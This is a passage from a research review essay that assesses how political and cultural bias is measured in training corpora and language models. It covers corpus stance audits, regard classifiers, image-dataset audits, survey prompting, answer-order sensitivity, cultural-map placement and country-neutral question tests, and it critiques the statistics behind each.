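| 1% for left, 0% for right | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| 2% for left, 0% for right | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.1 |
| 0% for left, 1% for right | 6.5% | 1.6% | 4.1 |

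A difference of one or two percentage points in the unmeasured error rate changes the ratio from near balance to four to one. Near balance is less likely than four to one, because it requires about half of the "left" labels to be wrong and none of the "right" ones.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme form of this problem at Pinterest, where the team estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags breaks no rules. The team therefore measures the classifier's error rates on a sample of the same content it is auditing. A corpus auditor could do the same. If people read 400 random documents that the classifier had labelled left, they would know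 its precision on that corpus to within about four or five percentage points. Recall is harder to measure, because the missed documents are scattered among a much larger number of neutral ones.

Ceron and colleagues also estimated the imbalance without the classifier, by counting documents from 94 news outlets. They had labelled each outlet left or right using human grades of its articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%. These figures support the direction of the imbalance but are weak evidence of its size, because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and a football report in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left-leaning text.

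The ratios were higher in the first version, where a different classifier found 2.8 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in Olmo 2's main corpus, and about 12 times as many in its example answers. The data also changed between versions, so it's unclear which change lowered the ratios.

### Stances on eight policy issues

A single left–right label can hide a mix of views, such as those of a libertarian blogger who wants open borders and no welfare state. Ceron and colleagues therefore also classified stances on eight policy issues. For each issue, a language model labels whether a document discusses it and, if so, whether the document supports it, opposes it or takes no clear position. Two people labelled 200 documents to test this method. Qwen3.6, one of the models the team tried, averaged 77% precision and 88% recall. Its lowest precision was 69%, on law and order.

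The table shows the number of RefinedWeb documents on each side. The balance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total, so it runs from −1 to 1.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded social welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy (alliances, trade, global institutions) | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
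| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, less debt) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |

Ceron and colleagues count support for the first four policies as left-leaning and support for the last four as right-leaning. RefinedWeb therefore leans left on all eight, but only barely on migration and on law and order. The other datasets lean the same way on every issue. The example answers for Olmo 3 are significantly more one-sided than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues.

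The team then measured the models' own stances on these issues with statements from voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters to parties. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each model's eight scores and those of its training data. The average was 0.88, where 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The Olmo 3 base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and after training on the example answers, the model correlates with those answers at 0.96. Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88. Pythia correlates with the Pile at 0.66, which is not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers.

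They conclude that model behaviour closely reflects the political content of the training data, and that most of this match arises during pretraining. That may well be true, but their correlations are weak evidence for it.

One problem is that each correlation is calculated from only eight points. The paper describes most of its confidence intervals as tight, but the one for Falcon 2 extends from 0.46 to 0.98.

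The pretraining corpora also resemble one another too closely for a high correlation to be good evidence that a model follows its own corpus rather than any large collection of English web text. Their stances correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one corpus will match the others almost as well. If a model correlates at *a* with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at *b* with a second, the model's correlation with the second must lie within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *ab*. The Olmo 3 base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, which correlates at 0.956 with RefinedWeb. The model's correlation with RefinedWeb must therefore be between 0.76 and 0.99, even though RefinedWeb was not part of its training data. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so the gap between Falcon 2's correlation with its corpus (0.88) and Pythia's (0.66) must come mostly from something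 other than the corpora's stances.

The way the issues are scored makes a high correlation even easier to get. A hypothetical model that leans left by the same amount on every issue, scoring 0.5 on the first four rows of the table and −0.5 on the last four, would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, even though its scores reflect nothing about where RefinedWeb leans strongly or weakly. It would correlate at 0.90 to 0.96 with the Pile and the two Olmo 2 corpora, for which Ceron and colleagues also published counts. These figures are at least as high as the average they found for real models, so their result mostly reflects that the corpora and the models both lean left overall. A more demanding test would score every issue so that a positive number always means left, then check whether each model leans furthest left where its own corpus does.

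Correlation also ignores how large the scores are. If a model's scores were all twice those of its corpus, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would be far more one-sided than the text.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched five open corpora for documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and classified the documents' political leaning. They then compared the answers of eight models with the corpora, with the views of Americans surveyed about the same cases, and with the court's rulings. The models' answers correlated strongly with the corpora. The comparison with the survey helps to separate the influence of web text from that of general American opinion, which could also explain the models' answers, but it doesn't separate the influence of one corpus from that of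 another.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish that changing the training data would change the model. Testing that would require experiments that alter the data. They also note that a left–right scale simplifies politics and discards centrist positions, that they could follow only Olmo 3 through all its training stages, and that they examined only English. They want developers to document what a corpus contains, but don't argue that it should contain equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text.

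### Regard for social groups

Stance classifiers deal with policies. To find out how a corpus describes people, auditors first find the passages about a group and then classify the regard each passage shows for that group. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for sentences from more than three million English documents in Common Crawl.

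The team started with 97 keywords for nationalities, religions, disabilities and other attributes. Keywords alone match many irrelevant sentences, such as ones about Asian cuisine or a blind date, so a second step checks whether the word refers to a person. For this step, the team had Mixtral, a large language model, judge 1,000 sentences per keyword, then trained a much smaller and cheaper model to imitate it. Agreement between the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59. People also labelled sentences for a few keywords, and their agreement with each other and with the models ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. The small model is therefore about as consistent as human readers, who often disagree with each other.

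Another small model, also trained on Mixtral's judgments, then labelled the regard for the person as positive, neutral or negative. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test set whose labels also came from Mixtral models. The score therefore measures how well the small model copies Mixtral, but not whether people would agree with either.

Udagawa and colleagues used these labels to improve an older method of finding stereotypes, which looks for words that occur unusually often near a group's name. For "arab", that method mostly returns geographic words like "palestinian" and "lebanon". Their score for a word *w*, a group *a* and a type of regard *r* is the smaller of two ratios. The first is the frequency of *w* in sentences about *a*, divided by its average frequency for all groups of the same kind. The second is the share of sentences with both *w* and *a* that have regard *r*, divided by one third,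 the average share across the three types.

Suppose "bomb" is four times as frequent in sentences about Arabs as in those about the average ethnic group, and 60% of the sentences with both words are negative. The two numbers are 4 and 1.8, so the score for negative regard is 1.8. A word scores highly only if it is both unusually frequent and consistent in tone. In the real data, the top negative words for "arab" include "terrorist" and "bomb", and the top positive words include "generosity" and "hospitality".

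The team checked the method against a published list of stereotypes about 53 nationalities. The 500 highest-scoring negative words per nationality included 47% of the offensive stereotypes on the list, compared with 25% when they ranked words by frequency alone.

Among the seven racial and ethnic keywords, "white" had the largest share of negative regard, at more than 20%. This does not show that the web is most hostile to white people. Much English writing treats white as the default, so writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is part of the story. Many of the sentences that do mention it are probably about racism or come from police descriptions, and the top negative words include "supremacist", "racists" and "mob". Sentences about white people that don't mention their race are not in the sample. The label is also not a measure of the writer's attitude, since a factual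 report of a crime counts as negative regard for the person who committed it.

This matters for the remedy that Udagawa and colleagues propose. They deleted negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences for every group. "Supremacist" then appeared near "white" 19% as often as before, and "terrorist" near "arab" 46% as often. Some drop was inevitable because they deleted the sentences in which those words were most common. One of their examples of a sentence to remove reports that three white men assaulted someone while making racist comments, so the procedure also removes coverage of racist attacks. They did not train a model on the rebalanced text, so its effect on a model's output is unknown.

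### Corpora of images and captions

Corpora that pair images with text have a longer history of such audits. The best-known are the LAION datasets, which contain links to web images and their captions. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs in the version with 400 million pairs. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of captions from that version and its successor, which has two billion English pairs. The share of captions flagged as hateful rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. The researchers attribute the rise to scale, but also mention that the makers of the larger dataset had loosened a filter. At such low rates, a small change in the classifier's false positives could produce the same difference.

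*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) relates the contents of an image dataset to the behaviour of models. The researchers used classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in the images. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. For more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", the researchers also calculated how often images captioned with the word show women rather than men. This share predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP, which matches images to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. This correlation is far firmer than one based on eight policy issues because it covers thousands of words. But another dataset might predict the models' bias nearly as well, since any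 large collection of photographs would probably show mostly male sailors. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who aren't white.

Classifier error is also a problem here. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two widely used face classifiers on the same 79,902 faces from a later LAION release. One labeled 57% to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, and the other labeled more than 70% male. Sampling error was about half a point, too small to explain the difference.

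## Putting opinion-survey questions to models

Auditing a corpus shows what text a model learned from. Researchers most often study the opinions in a model's output by giving it a public opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of people who took the same survey. Specialists wrote and tested the survey questions, the answer options are fixed, and thousands of people have already responded.

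### From survey question to answer distribution

Two datasets from 2023 established the method. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had put to Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which has surveyed people around the world about their values since 1981. In one question, people say whether they agree that "On the whole, men make better business executives than women do."

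An OpinionQA prompt consists of the question, the options labeled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". Santurkar and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the next token and keep only those of the option letters. Suppose options A to D have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, and option E, "Refused", has 0.10. They set E aside and divide the others by their total of 0.40, which gives a distribution of 50%, 25%, 20% and 5%. The refusal rate, calculated separately, is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. They ignore the remaining probability, which belongs to tokens that aren't option letters, such as the first word of "As an AI, I have no opinions".

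Many chatbot makers reveal only the largest few of these probabilities, or none. Researchers who study such models ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If the model picks an option with probability *p*, an estimate from *n* samples has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an option that it picks half the time, that is 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 with 100. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies of this kind. Ten took one answer per question, and only four took 100.

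### The representativeness score

OpinionQA's representativeness score measures how close a model's distribution of answers is to the public's. It accounts for the order of the options, so "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving 10% of the answers by one option counts as 0.1. Let *F*(*k*) and *G*(*k*) be the shares of the two distributions in the first *k* of *N* options. The distance is the sum of |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)| for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1. It is at most *N* − 1, so the score for one question is 1 − distance/(*N* − 1), and the overall score is the average over all questions.

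Suppose the public's answers split 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% over four options. The running totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A model that always picks the third option, the most common answer, has running totals of 0, 0 and 1. These differ from the public's by a total of 0.7, so the score is 1 − 0.7/3 = 0.77. A model that answers at random has running totals of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, for a total difference of only 0.4 and a score of 0.87.

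| What the model does | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the public exactly | 0 | 1.00 |
| Answers at random | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Always picks the third option | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Always picks the second or the fourth | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Always picks the first | 1.9 | 0.37 |

A model that has learned the majority view therefore scores lower than one that ignores the question. The score depends on both how widely the answers spread and which way they lean, and in this example the spread matters more. Individual members of this public would score only 0.66 on average, because each gives a single answer. A model whose probabilities match the public's perfectly would also average 0.66 if the researcher sampled just one answer from it.

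Random answers also look fairly close to everyone's. If a second public holds the opposite views, with a split of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the two publics score 0.73 with each other, but the random model scores 0.87 with each of them.

Durmus and colleagues instead use one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the distributions option by option and ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always picks "not at all".

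### What the first studies found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups were closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models resembled the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans resemble each other on climate change. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. For example, the base model davinci scored 0.772 for similarity to very conservative Americans and 0.768 for similarity to very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711.

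Both scores fell, at least partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and a model's scores are lower when its answers lack spread. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that post-training moved the model away from everyone. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each political group's most common answers instead of the full distributions, it closely matched liberals and moderates. They describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups, with 99% approval of Joe Biden. On religion, however, the model's answers were closer to those of conservatives.

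Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they were much more one-sided than people's answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

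Asking the model the questions in Russian left its answers closer to American than to Russian opinion. Asking it how someone from Russia would respond moved the answers towards the Russian average, but sometimes too far. For example, about 31% of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it was asked to answer as a Russian.

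### Answers that depend on the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked whether such results reflect the models themselves. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment, to 43 models. All of the models favoured certain answer letters regardless of the content of the options, and the smaller ones often strongly favoured A. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could change GPT-2's answers from mostly "male" to mostly "female".

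The researchers then repeated each question with the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. The base models' answers became spread almost evenly across the options. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but were usually still closer to random answers than to the census. GPT-4, the most census-like of them, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

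A model has no sex or health insurance, so spreading its answers evenly may be the most sensible way to respond to a census form. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern with the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the more the group appeared to resemble the models.

On a question with two options, a model that answers at random scores 1 with a group that splits 50–50 and 0.6 with a group that splits 90–10, whichever side the 90% are on. In the OpinionQA surveys, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly split answers within their categories, and the base models had seemed to represent these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models had seemed to represent badly, have the least evenly split answers.

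This largely refutes the claim that base models' answers reflect the views of poorer, moderate Americans. It is less of a problem for the claim that models shift leftward after post-training, because a model that puts 99% of its probability on one option isn't answering at random. The three models that departed from the pattern before the averaging were all large and post-trained.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

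Later work has mostly tested whether the answers stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) asked four families of models many versions of opinion and factual questions. They measured consistency as the share of versions that produced a model's most common answer to a question. Consistency averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. Rewording the instructions had little effect on opinion answers (consistency was 0.888), but changing the order of the options cut consistency to 0.328.

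That last figure may be too low. Reordering the options also cut consistency on factual questions to 0.485, even though a model that can answer a question correctly should do so in any order. The comparison may have matched answer letters instead of the options they labeled, which would make a model look inconsistent even if it chose the same option every time.

*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) reports that, in 13 small open models, switching between equivalent wordings of a prompt usually changed the answers more than telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person did.

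*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind claims that a model matches a culture, using five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first assumption is that the match is stable. To test this, researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the answer scale, and asked models for either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

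The researchers also ran a hiring test in which models judged pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the rating scale, the model's role, whether it saw the letters together, and whether it had to give reasons. Across six cultural dimensions, this made 24 comparisons, of which 13 showed a difference significant at the 1% level.

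The second assumption is that a match on some issues predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer for 65 countries, grouped the countries by all six dimensions, and checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance. A researcher who finds that a model resembles the Japanese on individualism therefore can't assume that it resembles them on anything else. Agreement was also close to chance for real people's answers, so the problem is at least partly in the dimensions.

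Researchers tested whether prompts can steer a model to a country's views by measuring distances between sets of answers. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that a program had optimised on real survey answers. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because a country's figures combine thousands of people's answers and so tend to lie near the middle of the scale. Most individual Brazilians would also be further from the Brazilian average than the Mexican average is.

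Khan and colleagues also revisited a well-known result, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to prefer one country's citizens on a four-point scale, it showed a clear ranking. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option for every pair of countries. They conclude that the ranking came from the forced choice. The neutral answers aren't necessarily more revealing, though, since post-training may have taught the model to avoid such comparisons. A leaning that appears only when the model is forced to choose could also still matter in tasks that require a choice.

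### One answer, many answers and the links between them

Libovický examined how the answers are generated, putting 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models either gave a score straight away or reasoned first. The program either took the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) or sampled from the probabilities. The table shows the mean squared difference from American answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

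| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Reasoned, greedy | Reasoned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the US and the UK differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of the six countries in the study, differ by 0.069. Depending on the column, Mistral is either about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other or much further from them than Iran is from Germany. Qwen, a Chinese model, is the closest of the four models to Americans in the first column and the furthest in the third. Part of the advantage of sampling is probably mechanical, because an average of many answers can fall between two options, as a country's average does, and a single answer can't.

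Libovický recommends letting the model reason and drawing at least 100 samples, partly because this is closer to how people use chatbots, which is a good reason. Libovický also mentions that this method matches human answers more closely, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because a researcher who picks the method with the best match can no longer use the match as evidence. EuroLLM's answers also moved further from American answers when it reasoned before giving a sampled answer.

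The study's most useful addition is a check on how answers to different questions correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the resulting tables of correlations. The distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between the models and Americans.

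The Mistral setup with the best average match, 0.022, had a distance of 1.62, and its answers were more tightly linked than people's. A simulated population could therefore have the right shares of religious people and environmentalists but the wrong number of people who are both. The links may have been tighter because the models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could refer back to earlier answers.

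### Placing models on a cultural map

Some researchers reduce survey answers to a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and personal freedom. To place a country, researchers average its answers to ten questions on subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. They then combine the averages into two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which countries differ most. Tao and others placed five OpenAI models on the map in the same way in 2024. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which the researchers attributed to the training text.

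Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They asked every question in 30 wordings, which combined ten descriptions of an average person with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one wording ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

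(*σ*(seed) + *σ*(prompt)) / *σ*(culture)

Here *σ*(seed) is the standard deviation of the answers across repetitions, *σ*(prompt) is the standard deviation across wordings, and *σ*(culture) is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. If the first two are 0.5 and 1.0 and the third is 1.2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25, so the noise exceeds the differences between models.

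The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations of model and question (42%). Larger models were not always more reliable. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's did so on two. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Two models had no position on the map because they refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1 declined the ones on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, declined the one on national pride.

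The threshold of 1 is stricter than it looks. Independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, rather than as a plain sum. In the example, the combined noise is √(0.5² + 1.0²), which lowers the ratio to 0.93. The ratio also describes a single answer to one wording, while each position on the map is an average over ten wordings.

The "signal" is also an odd choice for a cultural map because it doesn't include any countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, *σ*(culture) would be tiny and the ratio huge, even if that answer were far from every country's average. The ratio shows whether a researcher can tell one model from another. Testing whether a model's place among the countries is meaningful would require dividing by the spread between countries.

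The earlier study's broad result held up. With neutral wording, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including the Chinese ones, fell on the self-expression side of the map. This supports a general claim about where these models lie when the questions are in English, but not a claim that one of them is closer to Sweden than to the Netherlands.

### When a national average stands for a culture

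Even if a model's position were perfectly stable, it would be compared with a national average, which may describe hardly anyone in the country. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that their own averages have this limitation. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to survey statistics altogether. They argue that what a group regards as its culture often has little to do with the categories surveys use, and point out that Portuguese people love fado music whatever their education.

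As an alternative, they had young Portuguese people write 327 factual questions that didn't name the country but that anyone who grew up in Portugal could answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% correctly, and 78% when the prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context. The model had much of the knowledge but didn't assume that context by default. This is a good test of shared knowledge, but it can't replace a survey of values because the writers had to leave out questions on which Portuguese people disagree.

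Two studies from August 2026 use opinion surveys without averaging the answers by country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten recent commercial models with each of the 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They chose this survey partly because models may have memorised questions and results from the widely used World Values Survey. They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. If a person and a model are *d* steps apart on a scale with *R* options, the similarity for that question is 1 − *d*/*R*.

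The models were closer to people with more education and higher incomes, and closer to Protestants than to Muslims or Orthodox Christians. The widest gap between religious groups was 0.051, compared with 0.090 between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest. To check whether the country gap arose only because Swedes are richer and better educated, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same social make-up. The differences between countries hardly changed.

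Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and country together with 15 social characteristics explained 28% to 43%. Country therefore matters, but it does not explain most of the variation, some of which is between neighbours with the same income and schooling.

This score can favor models that choose middle options. If people spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one scores 0.76, and one that always picks an end scores 0.60. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are also the two that tended to answer at the midpoint, so ranking the models by this score would be unsafe. Wightman and colleagues found that people's own tendency to give extreme answers didn't explain the main differences between groups.

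Refusals have also become a larger problem. In the 2023 OpinionQA study, models trained on human feedback refused as little as 1–2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the time on the European questions. Wightman and colleagues had to drop eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) measures how much respondents agree with one another, using a method from anthropology called cultural consensus theory. The method computes the correlation between every pair of respondents. If one underlying pattern accounts for much of the variation in these correlations, the group has a strong consensus. Respondents who fit the pattern better get more weight in the group's consensus answer to each question. The researchers applied the method to people in ten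 countries and to ten models, each given six prompts that told it to answer for the country in question.

The results differed by subject in ways that a comparison of averages would not show. On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched people's on at least 80% of the questions, but the models agreed with each other more strongly than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed with each other more strongly than people did, but their consensus answers mostly differed from people's. On happiness, in the five countries with less ethnic diversity, the models agreed with each other much less than people did.

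The strength of the models' consensus is hard to interpret, though, because five of the ten belong to the Qwen family, and related models may agree for reasons unrelated to Peru or Japan.

### What survey prompting can still establish

Survey prompting can show how a particular version of a model answers particular questions. This is useful when people ask it similar questions, and it requires no claim about culture. The method can also detect large differences between two models, or between a base model and its assistant, if researchers ask both in the same way. They need to vary the order and wording, draw enough samples, report refusals, and check that the difference is larger than the variation these changes produce. Ceron and colleagues' results on policy statements support the same checks. Researchers should also report a similarity score alongside the scores of a model that answers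 at random and one that always picks the middle option, since either can score fairly well.

The firmest finding is probably that models' answers are one-sided. If a model gives 1% to an option that 41% of Americans choose, sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap, and the result is informative even if nobody can say which country the model resembles. A model's survey answers are much weaker evidence of what a population thinks. Researchers can tell whether the answers match a population's views only by comparing them with a real survey, and a good match may not carry over to questions that nobody has asked people.

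Careful repetition also can't show that a survey measures the same thing in a model as in a person. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability (getting consistent results) from validity (measuring what the test is supposed to measure). They also ask whether a concept like "values" means the same for a model as for a human. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which adapts its tests from economists' surveys of what people would pay for things, examines whether what a model says matches what it does. For example, a model may firmly disagree that men make better business executives than women and still make the executive a man in almost every story it writes.

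## Stories, open questions and indirect tests

A survey question can reveal to a model what the researcher is studying. Auditors can avoid this by asking for a story about a company's boss, in which the model still has to call the boss "he" or "she". They collect many stories and count how often the model makes each choice. If the boss is a man in nine stories out of ten, the model probably treats a male boss as the norm, even if its survey answers suggest otherwise.

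A single story is not evidence that a model is biased, because every character needs some sex, age and job. Even the proportions across thousands of stories can have another explanation. A model that makes most nurses women may be matching employment figures. A model may also fit its answers to the likely user, since someone who asks in Greek what people eat at Easter probably wants to know about Greece.

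### Questions that name no country

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, compiled 1,320 short questions about culture, such as "What traditional dances exist?", with 20 on each of 66 subjects. None of the questions names a country. They translated the questions into 23 other languages and put every version to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. They told each model to answer briefly and to choose the place itself. Another model then listed up to five places that each answer mentioned or implied, and it was right in 98% of the 264 cases they checked.

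The language of the prompt had the strongest effect. About two thirds of the answers concerned a country where that language is official, and the share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. It was lowest for prompts in English (31%) and highest for Assamese (83%), which is spoken mainly in north-eastern India. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues treat this as a bias, but much of it is probably a sensible guess about the reader. They also found that models name more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84).

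When the answers mentioned countries where the prompt's language isn't official, they mentioned Japan and the United States far more often than any others. Japan came first for five of the eight models and the US for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The totals exaggerate Japan's lead because they exclude a country whenever the prompt is in one of its official languages. They therefore omit mentions of the US in response to English prompts but include mentions of Japan, which English prompts produced more of than prompts in any other language. The table separates these cases.

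| Language of the prompt | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2,893 | left out |
| Japanese | left out | 736 |
| The other 22 languages | 10,368 | 8,782 |
| Total | 13,261 | 9,518 |

In the other 22 languages, Japan leads by 18% instead of 39%. It is ahead in 11 of them and the US in the other 11. The English row is still remarkable because Japan alone received almost as many mentions as all the countries where English is official, which together received about 3,300.

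Models may pick Japan as a distinctive example rather than because they treat Japanese life as normal. Many of the questions are about legends, dances and festivals, and the prompt instructs the model to pick a place to illustrate them. An American writer given the same task might choose Japan because it seems distinctive. The results by topic fit this reading. The US leads in geography and economics, Japan falls to third or fourth in politics and history, and Greece stands out in beliefs.

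*Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) comes closer to testing a model's unstated assumptions. The researchers used 4,000 prompts to request interview scripts set in ten cultures, and recorded whether the model wrote as an insider or an outsider. In an outsider's script, the interviewer might ask a local family why they take off their shoes at the door, a question an insider would have no reason to ask. The models mostly wrote as insiders when the setting was American, but did so much less often for less dominant cultures.

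Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which mentions become concentrated on a few countries. They compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, in English only, and used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the mentions were spread. If place *i* receives a share *pᵢ* of the mentions, entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives a score from 0, when every mention goes to one place, to 1, when all places get the same number. After post-training, the score fell in seven of the eight pairs and rose from 0.70 to 0.71 in the other, Gemma 2 9B.

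For Ai2's OLMo models, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues could also test the version trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Most of the change happened during the training on example answers. OLMo 2 7B's score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 in that stage and ended at 0.64. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the example answers and not from pretraining.

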